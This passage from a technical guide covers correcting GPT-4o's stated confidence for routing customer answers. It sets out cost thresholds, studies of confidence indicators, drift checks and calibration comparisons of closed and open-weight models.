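The measured-accuracy rule corrects each confidence value using only the answers given at that value, so its margins widen quickly where answers are few. The other two rules use all 100 answers for every value. The ±2 is misleading, however, because the one-parameter rule always leaves 50% at 50% and so can move 60% only a little, whether or not a small correction is right for the model.

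With 20 to 50 labels, the data can support at most one parameter. A one-parameter correction is reasonable if the model is right more than half the time and seldom states 100%. From about 100 labels, the logistic curve is better because it can correct a model that is mostly wrong. The code in *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon* adds a penalty to keep the curve stable on small sets. The penalty pulls a towards 1 and c towards 0, the values that leave the stated confidence unchanged.

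The measured-accuracy rule needs about 100 answers at each common value to bring the margin of error down to 10 points or less. Only a tenth of the answers in the company's test were at 60%, so that would take 1,000 labels. With fewer, the company could merge 60% with a neighbouring value or use the logistic curve for that value. Isotonic regression falls between the measured-accuracy rule and the logistic curve, and the evidence for it on small labelled sets is mixed. With 100 labels, it beat Platt scaling on the *Pinocchio* scores, which vary continuously, but it did worse than Platt scaling on all four sets of stated confidences in *Wired for Overconfidence*.

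Training a predictor takes thousands of graded replies. Xia and colleagues used about 2,000 questions per dataset, and Ulmer and colleagues used 12,000. *Pinocchio* reached 91% of its full performance with 2,000 replies and 96% with 5,000.

These figures cover only fitting. Estimating the remaining overconfidence to within 5 points takes about 300 more labels, so a company with 400 in total might fit a logistic curve on 100 and keep the other 300 for testing. If its enquiries include easy and hard kinds, it should check the corrected confidence on each kind separately, and fit a second curve only where the first clearly fails.

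## Acting on the corrected confidence and keeping it valid

Once the company has corrected GPT-4o's confidences, its software can use them to decide which answers go straight to customers and which questions go to a member of staff. The right decision depends on what each outcome costs. If a wrong answer costs E and a referral costs R, then sending an answer that has probability p of being right costs (1 − p) × E on average. The software should send the answer when this is less than the cost of a referral:

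(1 − p) × E < R, or equivalently p > 1 − R/E

Suppose an error costs the company 10 units and a referral costs 3. The threshold is then 1 − 3/10, or 70%. On the 100 answers in the company's test, four policies would have these costs:

| Policy | Answers sent | Errors among them | Referrals | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refer everything | 0 | 0 | 100 | 300 |
| Send everything | 100 | 29 | 0 | 290 |
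| Use stated confidences (95%, 90%, 60%) | 90 | 24 | 10 | 270 |
| Use corrected confidences (80%, 60%, 50%) | 60 | 12 | 40 | 240 |

The last two policies differ only on the 30 answers that GPT-4o gave with 90% confidence. Twelve of those are wrong, so sending all 30 costs 120, while referring them costs 90.

Acting on uncorrected confidences can be worse than ignoring them. If a referral cost only 1 unit, the threshold would be 90% and none of the corrected values would reach it, so the company would refer everything, at a cost of 100 units. Software that used the uncorrected confidences would still send the 60 answers stated at 95%, for a total cost of 160 units.

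The choice of correction rule made little difference to the calibration scores, but it can matter near a threshold. The logistic curve turns a stated 90% into 68%, so the software refers those answers. The one-parameter rule with b = 0.5 turns it into 75%, so the software sends them and the cost goes back up to 270. The company can't be sure which decision is right, because the 60% accuracy comes from only 30 answers and has a margin of error of 17 points. However, a wrong decision close to the threshold adds little cost. If the true accuracy were 75%, referring 30 such answers would cost 90, while sending them would cost 75.

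Better discrimination lowers the cost further. When the company asked each of the 60 questions at 95% four more times, all five answers matched on 45 of them, and 41 of those 45 were right. Sending only those 45 answers and referring the other 55 questions would cost 205 units, a saving of 35. This takes 240 extra calls, so it is worthwhile if each call costs less than about 0.15 units.

The rule also assumes that staff never make mistakes. If they get 5% of referred questions wrong, a referral costs 3 + 0.05 × 10 = 3.5 units, and the threshold falls to 65%.

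### Showing the number to customers

The company could instead print the confidence beside each answer and let customers decide what to check. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, tested such indicators on 5,151 US adults who use generative AI at least monthly. Each participant saw one screenshot of a chatbot answering a question about a snake plant, a physics problem or the dose of a blood-pressure drug. The answer was either right or wrong, and it came with no indicator, a label of high or low confidence, a more prominent bubble with the same information, a percentage (85% or 30%), source icons, or source icons plus confident or doubtful wording.

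People initially trusted percentages least, and significantly less than labels and source icons, although the differences were only 0.13 and 0.16 standard deviations. Across the four kinds of confidence indicator, people rated the accuracy of answers marked as high confidence at 3.77 out of 5, and those marked as low confidence at 3.62. Marking an answer as low confidence therefore did little to make people doubt it.

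After participants learned whether the answer was right, the type of indicator no longer significantly affected their trust. Among those who had seen a confidence indicator, trust rose by 0.45 points on average if the answer was right and fell by 1.42 if it was wrong. Warren and colleagues report that high confidence in a wrong answer damaged trust more than low confidence in a right one.

The experiment paired high and low confidence with right and wrong answers at random, and each person saw only one answer, so it can't show whether customers would learn to use an accurate percentage over many enquiries. It also measured opinions, not whether people went on to check the answer.

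Interviews with eight users suggest that percentages are a problem because people interpret them differently. Most preferred percentages to labels, but some took the figure as the chance that the answer was right, and others as the share of the answer that was right or that matched its source. One participant thought high confidence meant the system had already checked the answer, so she didn't need to.

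Other experiments also found limited benefits from warnings and confidence levels. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), high certainty from an AI system raised people's confidence in their own decisions by about a quarter of a point on a seven-point scale. *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026) tested risk warnings for health questions on 500 people. The warnings lowered trust in language models but didn't make people more confident about when to rely on them.

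The company should therefore leave the routing to its software and not show customers GPT-4o's raw percentages. A fifth of the answers marked 95% would be wrong, and some customers would read 95% as a sign that they needn't check. If the company shows a figure, it should be the corrected one, with an explanation such as "About 80 in 100 answers like this one are right" and a source the customer can open. Warren and colleagues suggest that cautious indicators may be preferable because confident errors do more harm. For routing, the company can allow for that harm by raising the cost it assigns to an error, which raises the threshold. Lowering the confidences as well would count the same harm twice.

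### When the enquiries change

The threshold works only while answers with a stated confidence of 95% are still correct about 80% of the time. That accuracy can change if customers ask harder questions or phrase them differently, if someone edits the prompt, or if the vendor replaces the model.

The table adds costs to the earlier example of harder and easier enquiries. In that example, GPT-4o states each confidence level as often as it did in the test.

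| Enquiries | Accuracy at 95%, 90% and 60% | Cost with old correction | Cost after refitting |
|---|---|---|---|
| As in the test | 80%, 60%, 50% | 240 | 240 |
| Harder | 60%, 40%, 30% | 360 | 300 |
| Easier | 95%, 90%, 60% | 150 | 90 |

On harder enquiries, the old correction is worse than referring everything, which always costs 300. On easier ones, it sends staff 30 questions that GPT-4o could have answered. The confidences are identical in all three rows, so the software can't detect either change from them.

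Calibration error varies even more across real question sets. In *Calibration Is Not Enough*, Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026) tested eleven models, including GPT-4o, on four sets of factual questions. The average ECE of stated confidence was 0.15 on SciQ and 0.61 on PopQA.

### Rewording and edited prompts

The main aim of Xia and colleagues was to measure how confidence responds to changes in language. They define three scores:

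- **Robustness** covers ten wordings of the instruction, such as "answer the question" and "provide an answer". It is 1 minus the standard deviation of the confidence across the wordings that produced the same answer, averaged over questions.
- **Stability** covers ten replies to one prompt, sampled at a temperature of 0.7. It is 1 minus the average standard deviation of the confidence within the largest group of replies that share a meaning.
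- **Sensitivity** compares the largest and smallest groups of replies. It is the average gap in confidence between the two groups, compared with the average gap within the largest group.

A good confidence score should be high on all three. A model that always stated 95% would get a perfect 1 for robustness and stability but 0 for sensitivity. The results for GPT-4o, over all four question sets, were:

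| Confidence | ECE | AUROC | Robustness | Stability | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated | 0.258 | 0.701 | 0.962 | 0.985 | 0.109 |
| Token probability of the answer | 0.264 | 0.678 | 0.949 | 0.916 | 0.216 |
| The same after Platt scaling | 0.076 | 0.649 | 0.990 | 0.982 | 0.047 |
| Token probability of "True" when asked to judge the answer | 0.295 | 0.733 | 0.976 | 0.988 | 0.226 |
| Separately trained predictor | 0.104 | 0.704 | 0.982 | 0.960 | 0.091 |

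A robustness of 0.962 means that stated confidence had an average standard deviation of 3.8 points across wordings. In the company's test, the threshold falls between 90% and 95%, so a 5-point drop from 95% crosses it. Confidence on a few questions can also vary much more than the average. When asked which element has the symbol Ti, the open-weight model Mistral Large gave equivalent answers under all ten wordings, but its stated confidence was 100% under five of them and 0% under the other five.

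Robustness also does not account for wordings that change the answer. On average across the models, only 64% of the wordings on PopQA and 88% on TriviaQA led to the same answer as the default wording. A seemingly harmless edit can therefore change the accuracy as well as the confidence.

Rewording the request for the confidence had a larger effect than rewording the request for the answer. Xia and colleagues tried seven versions of the confidence request, which varied the scale, replaced "probability" with "confidence" or "certainty", or asked for a phrase instead of a number. The stated confidence had a standard deviation of about 9 points across these versions (average robustness 0.913), compared with about 1 point when they reworded only the request for the answer (0.986). Switching from numbers to phrases changed it more than changing the scale or the key word did. Any edit to this part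 of the prompt therefore calls for a new correction.

Stated confidence can also have low sensitivity, meaning that it changes little between answers with different meanings. When GPT-4o gave several answers to the same question, its stated confidence differed by only about 11 points more between answers with different meanings than between equivalent ones. Across the models tested, sensitivity was barely higher when one answer was right and the other wrong (0.089) than when both were right or both were wrong (0.084). The "True" probability separated these cases better (0.347 and 0.231), but it requires logprobs.

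Xia and colleagues varied the instructions but not the questions, so their results don't show how GPT-4o would respond to customers who phrase the same enquiry differently. The company can test this without knowing the right answers, by rewording recent enquiries in several ways, giving each version to the model, and counting how often the confidence crosses the threshold while the answer stays the same. That count is more useful than a standard deviation, because a drop from 95% to 90% changes the decision even though it is smaller than a drop from 90% to 60%, which doesn't.

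### Different answers on different days

A model can also answer the same question differently from one day to the next. For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the first report from its benchmark, the UK's independent fact-checking charity Full Fact put the same questions to leading AI models every day for ten weeks. It manually assessed the repeated answers to 22 of the questions. Many answers were reliable, but a handful of cases showed clear failures of consistency, and one model abandoned a coherent answer altogether.

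The wording of the answers did not reliably show when they were wrong. Full Fact found that chatbots sometimes presented outdated information as current, and several gave a rule that applied in one part of the UK as if it applied everywhere, without the necessary caveats. In an earlier analysis, Full Fact (2026) reported that multiple models gave false information about fake content and claims circulating online, both before and after the charity had written about them. These findings are about the wording of ordinary replies, so they don't show whether the models, if asked for a percentage confidence, would have given a lower one on the days when they answered wrongly.

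Health answers show the same gap between tone and accuracy. A study described by BMJ Future Health (2026) put 250 questions to five chatbots, which did best on vaccines and cancer and worst on stem cells, athletic performance and nutrition. The chatbots consistently worded their answers with certainty and refused to answer only twice.

Models don't always give the same answer to a question, even an easy one. In *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent*, Rojas (2026) reports that the leading model scored 92.4% on Google DeepMind's *Humanity's First Exam*, which measures how often models get easy questions right every time.

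Using a dated snapshot prevents the vendor from changing the model unnoticed, but the replies still vary at random, and facts still go out of date, including the answers in the company's labelled set. If a refund policy changes and nobody updates the set, the test will mark correct answers wrong and outdated ones right.

### A schedule of checks

Staff produce a new label each time they resolve a referred question, but only answers below the threshold are referred. Nobody checks the answers that go straight to customers, where an error costs 10 units, so the company also needs to grade a random sample of those.

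A monthly sample of 50 answers would be enough to catch a serious decline. Sending answers stops being worthwhile when their accuracy falls below 70%, so the company could investigate whenever fewer than 35 of the 50 are right. If accuracy is still 80%, this rule will raise a false alarm about 3% of the time. If accuracy has fallen to 60%, the rule will catch the decline about 90% of the time.

| When | What to run | What to do |
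|---|---|---|
| Every month | 50 random answers that went to customers | If fewer than 35 are right, rerun the labelled set and refit |
| After any edit to the prompt, scale or reasoning effort | The whole labelled set | Refit before using the new version |
| Before a new snapshot or model | The whole labelled set on both models | Compare the reliability tables and refit before switching |
| Every three months | A review of the labelled set | Update old answers and add recent enquiries |

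The company should keep the labelled set private and store it, along with every prompt and reply, on its own systems. OpenAI set 30 November 2026 as the shutdown date for both its Evals tools for testing models and the reusable prompts that customers stored on its platform. It told customers to move the prompt text into their own code, which also makes it easier to see when someone has edited a prompt.

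### Replacing GPT-4o with GPT-6 Luna

This comparison is urgent because the company can't collect new GPT-4o replies after the model shuts down on 14 January 2027. OpenAI's policy is to give at least six months' notice before retiring a generally available model, but its schedule lists the notice for GPT-4o as 14 October, only three months before the shutdown. A company that relies on a closed model should have its labelled set ready before any retirement announcement.

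OpenAI advises customers to run representative requests on both models and compare outputs, latency and cost before switching. The company should compare confidences as well. It should run both models on the same questions, with GPT-6 Luna at the reasoning effort it will use for customers. The results might look like this, with invented figures for both models:

| Stated confidence | GPT-4o: answers | GPT-4o: accuracy | GPT-6 Luna: answers | GPT-6 Luna: accuracy |
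|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 0 | – | 50 | 90% |
| 95% | 60 | 80% | 30 | 60% |
| 90% | 30 | 60% | 10 | 60% |
| 60% | 10 | 50% | 10 | 50% |
| All | 100 | 71% | 100 | 74% |

Luna is slightly more accurate, and both models are overconfident by 19 points and have an ECE of 0.19. But answers stated at 95% are now right 60% of the time instead of 80%, and the old correction has no entry for 99%. Most of the benefit of changing models depends on refitting the correction. If the software kept the old one and treated 99% like 95%, it would send 80 answers, 17 of them wrong, for a total cost of 230. With a refitted correction, it would send only the 50 answers at 99%, for a total cost of 200.

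Real models also differ in how they state confidence. Lenz Research compared several leading models' verdicts on factual claims and found that the models rated their confidence 9 or 10 out of 10 for 76% of their answers. The models agreed much less on confidence than on the verdicts. Two models can therefore give the same answer to an enquiry but state confidence scores that fall on different sides of a threshold.

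The company should also test more than one prompt on Luna, since Hsiao found that the same additions affected older and newer models differently. It can then fit a correction for the best prompt and check it on questions it didn't use to choose the prompt or fit the correction. Until it has done this, it could keep using GPT-4o or, after the shutdown, refer every question.

A test of 100 questions is too small to settle the comparison. Luna's 60% accuracy at a stated 95% comes from 30 answers, so the true figure could be above the 70% threshold. A test of 400 questions in the same proportions would include 120 such answers and reduce the margin of error to about 9 points, just enough to show that the company should refer them.

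## Closed and open-weight models under the same prompts

When researchers gave closed and open-weight models the same prompts, neither kind was consistently better calibrated. Calibration depends far more on how many questions a model gets right than on whether its weights are open. It also depends to some extent on whether the model reasons at length before answering. A company that has to replace GPT-4o therefore can't expect better calibration just by choosing another closed model over an open-weight one such as Llama, DeepSeek or Qwen.

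### Eleven models on six question sets

Michael and colleagues registered their analysis plan in advance and tested seven closed models and four open-weight ones (DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1, and Llama 3.1 with 8 and 70 billion parameters). Overall, the models' mean confidence was 88% and their accuracy was 79%, but the gap differed greatly between the six question sets. In one set, HaluEval, the models judged answers that came with the questions, about half of which were deliberately false.

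The following comparison averages each model's published ECE. Michael and colleagues class five of the models as reasoning models (o3, DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, and Claude Sonnet 3.7 and 4) and the other six as chat models.

| Question set | Closed (7) | Open-weight (4) | Reasoning (5) | Chat (6) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True-or-false trivia (BoolQ) | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.10 | 0.12 |
| Judging supplied answers (HaluEval) | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.20 |
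| Law-school logic puzzles | 0.26 | 0.37 | 0.19 | 0.40 |
| Life expectancy | 0.09 | 0.12 | 0.04 | 0.15 |
| Reading comprehension | 0.15 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.16 |
| Science questions (SciQ) | 0.07 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.07 |
| Average | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.11 | 0.18 |

The closed models did better on three sets and the open-weight models on the other three. The reasoning models had the lower average on all six, although the difference was negligible on the reading and science questions.

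Individual reasoning models could still be poorly calibrated. On HaluEval, Claude Sonnet 4 stated a mean confidence of 96% when only 52% of the answers were right, and its ECE of 0.45 was the worst of the eleven models. On the science questions, o3 was the worst calibrated. It was right 98% of the time but stated a mean confidence of only 83%.

### Why hard questions produce overconfidence

On the logic puzzles, GPT-4o was right 36% of the time, and its mean stated confidence was 86%. On the reading questions, it was right 93% of the time, and its mean stated confidence was 79%. Psychologists described the same overconfidence on hard questions and underconfidence on easy ones in people in the 1970s, and they call it the hard-easy effect.

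Even a perfectly calibrated model can show the effect. Suppose half of a test's questions are easy, with a 90% chance of a right answer, and half are hard, with a 50% chance. The model misclassifies a quarter of each kind. It is then right on 80% of the questions it classifies as easy (¾ × 90% + ¼ × 50%) and 60% of those it classifies as hard. If it states 80% confidence for the first group and 60% for the second, it is perfectly calibrated. Yet its mean confidence is 75% on the easy questions, where its accuracy is 90%, and 65% on the hard ones, where its accuracy is 50%.

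Statisticians call this regression to the mean. Confidence is an imperfect signal of difficulty, so it varies less than accuracy and stays closer to the average. Michael and colleagues favour this explanation, but add that a model can lack relevant knowledge without any sign that the knowledge is missing, which would also make it overconfident on average.

Misjudged difficulty is a less convincing explanation for the life-expectancy results, because each question's difficulty is clear from the prompt. A guess is obviously less likely to be within 1 year of the truth than within 20. Yet between those two margins, the models' mean confidence rose only a little more than half as much as the real probability of success.

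Michael and colleagues measured this insensitivity by regressing each model's overconfidence on difficulty, which they defined as 1 minus the best possible guess's chance of success. A coefficient of 0 means that confidence falls as fast as that chance, and 1 means that it doesn't fall at all. The last column of the table shows the share of replies with strong evidence that the model had memorised the official US life tables.

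| Model | Weights | Class | ECE | Hard-easy coefficient | Memorised tables |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Closed | Reasoning | 0.025 | 0.09 | 71.0% |
| o3 | Closed | Reasoning | 0.029 | 0.19 | 50.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Open | Reasoning | 0.031 | 0.05 | 71.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | Closed | Reasoning | 0.040 | 0.18 | 0.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Closed | Reasoning | 0.063 | 0.33 | 0.3% |
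| GPT-4o | Closed | Chat | 0.085 | 0.60 | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Closed | Chat | 0.098 | 0.19 | 34.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Open | Chat | 0.124 | 0.78 | 0.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Open | Chat | 0.142 | 0.94 | 9.9% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Open | Chat | 0.185 | 0.87 | 7.5% |
| Claude Haiku 3 | Closed | Chat | 0.267 | 1.00 | 0% |

Accuracy can't explain these differences. Ten of the eleven models scored between 53.0% and 54.5%, close to the maximum of 56.8%, and only the smallest Llama scored lower. GPT-4o was better calibrated than all three open-weight chat models, but Claude Haiku 3 was worse than any of them. The average ECE was 0.150 for both the closed and the open-weight chat models.

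The reasoning models also made finer distinctions. Multiples of 5% made up 61% of their stated confidences, compared with 91% of the chat models'. The average correlation between stated confidence and the real probability was 0.94 for the reasoning models and 0.48 for the chat models.

Memorisation weakens this evidence. To detect it, Michael and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4 check the explanation in each reply for specific values from the tables. DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3 each had fewer than 50 replies with no sign of memorisation. Claude Sonnet 3.7 had 692 such replies, with an ECE of 0.037, and GPT-4o had 706, with an ECE of 0.084.

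Even the Claude result may not be due to built-in reasoning. On the logic puzzles, o3, DeepSeek-R1 and both Gemini models were right at least 95% of the time. Claude Sonnet 3.7 and 4 were right 42% and 45% of the time, not far above the 29% to 38% of the other chat models. This suggests Gemini 2.5 Flash was reasoning at length during the test and the two Claude models were not. Regrouping these three models accordingly still leaves a large gap on life expectancy, with an average ECE of 0.05 for the reasoning group and 0.13 for the rest, but every model in the reasoning group would then be one that included memorised tables in at least a third of its replies.

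### Switching reasoning on and off

Comparing a model with itself measures the effect of reasoning more cleanly. Alibaba's open-weight Qwen3 models can answer with or without a long chain of reasoning, using the same weights. *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models* tested them in both modes as part of a comparison of 80 models on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with about 12,000 questions. Every model received the same prompt, which asked for a brief step-by-step analysis, an answer and a confidence from 0 to 100.

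| Qwen3 size | Accuracy: off → on | ECE: off → on | AUROC: off → on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | 52.9% → 76.6% | 0.370 → 0.165 | 0.691 → 0.783 |
| 8 billion | 58.7% → 84.0% | 0.320 → 0.073 | 0.712 → 0.764 |
| 14 billion | 63.2% → 82.9% | 0.266 → 0.096 | 0.704 → 0.750 |
| 32 billion | 69.7% → 84.1% | 0.228 → 0.099 | 0.689 → 0.733 |
| 235 billion | 72.8% → 88.0% | 0.193 → 0.025 | 0.727 → 0.778 |

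In each row, ECE fell by about as much as accuracy rose. The models were as confident as before, and more of their answers were right. This suggests that the improvement in calibration depended on higher accuracy, although the study concludes that reasoning improves confidence without needing it. The increase in AUROC, 0.04 to 0.09 for these five sizes, is better evidence that the confidences themselves improved. The smallest Qwen3, with 0.6 billion parameters, showed no gain in AUROC.

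In at least one case, the benefit disappears when accuracy is about equal. Qwen3 1.7B with reasoning was right 69.5% of the time, with an ECE of 0.249 and an AUROC of 0.686. Qwen3 32B without reasoning was right 69.7% of the time, with an ECE of 0.228 and an AUROC of 0.689.

The gains in the table may also be too large. The study dropped unreadable replies, and reasoning models often ran out of space before giving an answer or a confidence. The cut-off replies probably came mostly from hard questions. Microsoft's small Phi-4-reasoning model scored 91.5% accuracy, compared with 84.6% for the much larger DeepSeek-R1, which would be surprising if both had been graded on the same questions.

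A similar test is possible on OpenAI's GPT-5, a closed model, because users can set its reasoning effort. ffrench-Constant and colleagues found that its Brier score improved from 0.141 at low effort to 0.117 at standard effort, but did not improve further at high effort (0.121). Accuracy stayed between 74.9% and 76.6%, so more right answers can explain only part of the improvement over low effort.

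### Differences among closed models

The GPT-5 results come from ConfidenceBench, which has 200 private multiple-choice questions. The questions are split equally among spatial puzzles, precise calculations, the exact wording of well-known books, and facts that nobody could know without having been there, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day. All 15 models tested are closed, so the results show how much closed models differ from each other but not how they compare with open-weight models.

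A calibrated guesser, who picks one of the four options at random and always states 25% confidence, would have an expected Brier score of 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.1875. Five of the 15 models did worse. But this is a demanding standard, because the score for a constant confidence depends on accuracy, and someone who is nearly always wrong can score well by always stating a confidence near zero. The last column of the table allows a more direct comparison by showing the score each model would have had if it had always stated its own overall accuracy.

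| Model | Accuracy | Brier score | Always stating its accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 0.103 | 0.182 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82.7% | 0.103 | 0.143 |
| GPT-5, standard effort | 76.6% | 0.117 | 0.179 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 69.0% | 0.145 | 0.214 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 67.3% | 0.191 | 0.220 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.4% | 0.213 | 0.212 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 60.6% | 0.227 | 0.239 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 57.8% | 0.251 | 0.244 |
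| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.3% | 0.367 | 0.247 |

Of the five models that did worse than the guesser, only Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite clearly did worse than their own constant. Flash-Lite belongs to the same generation as Gemini 3.1 Pro, one of the two best models. Nearly all of Flash-Lite's confidences were either close to 25% or above 80%, and it was most overconfident on the spatial and book questions.

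Refusals complicate the comparison between vendors. GPT-5 Nano, OpenAI's smallest model in the test, gave no usable answer to 18.7% of questions, mostly because it declined to quote copyrighted books. The scoring treated each of these replies as a random guess with 25% confidence. Claude models almost never refused, so their scores reflect the confidence they stated.

A human volunteer with internet access and one minute per question was right 70.5% of the time and had a Brier score of 0.105. That is level with the best models, but one person is too few to represent people in general.

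### Scores on *Humanity's Last Exam*

Calibration errors on *Humanity's Last Exam* have fallen a long way since GPT-4o's 89%. These root-mean-square errors, in percentage points, are best read alongside accuracy because the exam's writers chose questions that earlier models got wrong. The table lists results published between April 2025 and May 2026. The two models marked "open" have downloadable weights.

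| Model | Weights | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Closed | 2.7% | 89 |
| Amazon Nova Pro | Closed | 4.4% | 80 |
| o1 | Closed | 8.0% | 83 |
| GLM 4.5 | Open | 8.3% | 79 |
| o4-mini | Closed | 18.1% | 57 |
| o3 | Closed | 20.3% | 34 |
| Kimi K2.5 | Open | 24.4% | 67 |
| GPT-5 | Closed | 25.3% | 50 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Closed | 36.2% | 47 |
| Muse Spark | Closed | 40.6% | 50 |
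| GPT-5.4 Pro | Closed | 44.3% | 38 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Closed | 46.4% | 51 |

In two cases, an open-weight model can be compared with a closed model of similar accuracy. The open-weight GLM 4.5 had a slightly lower calibration error than o1, while the open-weight Kimi K2.5 had a much higher one than GPT-5.

o3 had the lowest error in the table, but this does not show that it recognised its mistakes. In *How Calibrated Are OpenAI’s o3 and o4-mini?*, Han, Lee and colleagues (2025) replaced each model's confidences with random numbers from 0 to 100. For o3, the random numbers had an error of 36, not significantly different from the model's own 34. For o1, they had an error of 45, far below the model's 83. o3's confidences were spread almost evenly over the scale, and its accuracy did not clearly rise with them.

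On school mathematics problems, o3's lower confidence hurt its calibration. It was right 96.7% of the time but stated a mean confidence of 84%, which gave it an error of 24. o1 and o3-mini stated 100% almost every time and had errors of 4. o3 was also underconfident on the science questions used by Michael and colleagues. When Han and colleagues also asked o3 to explain its confidence, its error fell from 24 to 9, even though it didn't give an explanation.

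Later models have higher accuracy, which lowers their calibration error even if their stated confidences have not improved. In the *Humanity's Last Exam* standings on 1 May 2026, GPT-5.4 Pro had 44.3% accuracy and a calibration error of 38. At that accuracy, random confidences spread evenly from 0 to 100 would have a root-mean-square error of only 29, so GPT-5.4 Pro still did worse than random numbers by this measure. However, calibration error does not measure how well the model's confidences separated right answers from wrong ones.

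These standings predate GPT-6, Claude Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4. Artificial Analysis, an independent tester, reports accuracy on the exam but not calibration error. It lists the earlier Claude Fable 5 at 55.5% accuracy. A model with that accuracy could state 95% confidence in every answer and have a calibration error of about 40, less than half of GPT-4o's.

### Where closed models appear to lead

Closed models show their clearest lead in tests of computer use. In *Uncertainty Quantification for Computer-Use Agents*, Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues (2026) gave models a screenshot and an instruction and asked where to click. They tested three closed models, two general open-weight models and two open-weight models specialised for clicking, on four datasets. The average AUROC of stated confidence was 0.684 for the closed models, 0.597 for the general open-weight models and 0.539 for the specialised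 ones.

Most of this lead comes from one vendor:

| Closed model | AUROC on the four datasets | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.966, 0.817, 0.880, 0.636 | 0.82 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.556, 0.711, 0.703, 0.723 | 0.67 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.524, 0.695, 0.478, 0.516 | 0.55 |

Without Gemini, the closed average would be 0.61, barely above that of the general open-weight models, and Claude's average is below theirs.

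Gemini's highest score came on the easiest dataset, where its confidences formed two clusters. It gave 125 clicks an average confidence of about 94%, and 95% of them were right. It gave the other 148 a confidence of about zero, and 2% of those were right. Its overall accuracy was 45%, while all four open-weight models were at least 87% accurate. Confidence that identifies failures this well is valuable, but many of Gemini's failures may have had an obvious common cause, such as trouble with the task format. Its confidence might be less informative on subtler mistakes.

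The two general open-weight models, both versions of Qwen2.5-VL, were also about a year older than the closed ones. Kumar and colleagues suggest that general capability and post-training both contribute to the closed models' lead.

### Comparing models of equal accuracy

The invented test of 100 answers shows how accuracy distorts a comparison of calibration. GPT-4o stated a mean confidence of 90% and got 71 answers right. A model that stated the same confidences and got 85 right would be overconfident by 5 points instead of 19, even if its confidences were no better at picking out its errors. The 80-model study includes several closed and open-weight models that had nearly the same accuracy on MMLU-Pro:

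| Closed / open-weight | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini / Llama 3.1 70B | 60.1% / 61.0% | 0.286 / 0.282 | 0.740 / 0.638 |
| GPT-4o / Llama 3.1 405B | 72.6% / 72.2% | 0.208 / 0.165 | 0.706 / 0.712 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet / DeepSeek's chat model | 78.2% / 78.4% | 0.119 / 0.112 | 0.755 / 0.757 |
| GPT-4.1 / Llama 4 Maverick | 79.1% / 78.7% | 0.176 / 0.131 | 0.748 / 0.727 |
| Grok 3 mini / Qwen3-14B with reasoning | 82.9% / 82.9% | 0.102 / 0.096 | 0.791 / 0.750 |

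The open-weight model had the lower ECE in all five pairs, though the difference was less than 0.01 in three of them. The closed model had the higher AUROC in three pairs, and the AUROCs were nearly equal in the other two. Other pairings would give different results. For example, the closed Grok 3, with an accuracy of 77.4%, had an ECE of 0.081 and an AUROC of 0.790, both better than those of the open-weight models of similar accuracy in the table.

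The largest gap in AUROC, between GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.1 70B, partly reflects how the models express their confidence as a number. The study removed the numbers from the replies and had Llama 4 Maverick estimate each model's confidence from its wording instead. AUROC rose to 0.759 for GPT-4o mini and 0.718 for Llama 3.1 70B, and the gap shrank from 0.10 to 0.04.

Matching accuracy doesn't remove every difference between the two kinds of model:

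- **Size.** Vendors rarely disclose how large their models are. Among the Llama 3.1 models, ECE fell from 0.361 at 8 billion parameters to 0.165 at 405 billion, and AUROC rose from 0.599 to 0.712. An average over all open-weight models would therefore be misleading, because it would include many models far smaller than anything a vendor sells as its main product.
- **Release date.** On ConfidenceBench, the Brier score of Claude Sonnet improved from 0.251 for version 4 to 0.183 for 4.5 and 0.145 for 4.6. Comparing an old open-weight model with a new closed one could easily mistake that kind of progress for an effect of closed weights.
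- **Post-training.** Vendors sell models that have been through post-training, while open-weight developers often publish the pre-trained base as well. In the 14-billion-parameter Qwen3, post-training improved the AUROC of stated confidence from 0.624 to 0.704 and its ECE from 0.335 to 0.266. It made the ECE of token probabilities slightly worse, from 0.270 to 0.292.
- **Hidden processing.** A vendor can add its own instructions to a request without telling the customer. Researchers who run an open-weight model themselves control the whole prompt, but a hosting company might serve a compressed version. In the 80-model study, compression usually changed the scores only slightly.

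The fairest single comparison is between GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B. Both date from mid-2024, neither has built-in reasoning, and their accuracy differed by less than half a point. GPT-4o was somewhat more overconfident, but the two models' confidence separated right answers from wrong ones about equally well. Michael and colleagues also found mixed results when comparing GPT-4o with the smaller Llama 3.1 70B. GPT-4o had lower ECE on trivia, logic and life expectancy, but higher ECE on supplied answers, reading and science.

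This leaves little reason to expect better confidences from a model just because it is closed. The gap between Gemini 3.1 Pro and Flash-Lite, two closed models from one company, is far larger than the gap in any matched pair. A company choosing a model should therefore compare the candidates on its own labelled questions.

### Choosing a method on a different model

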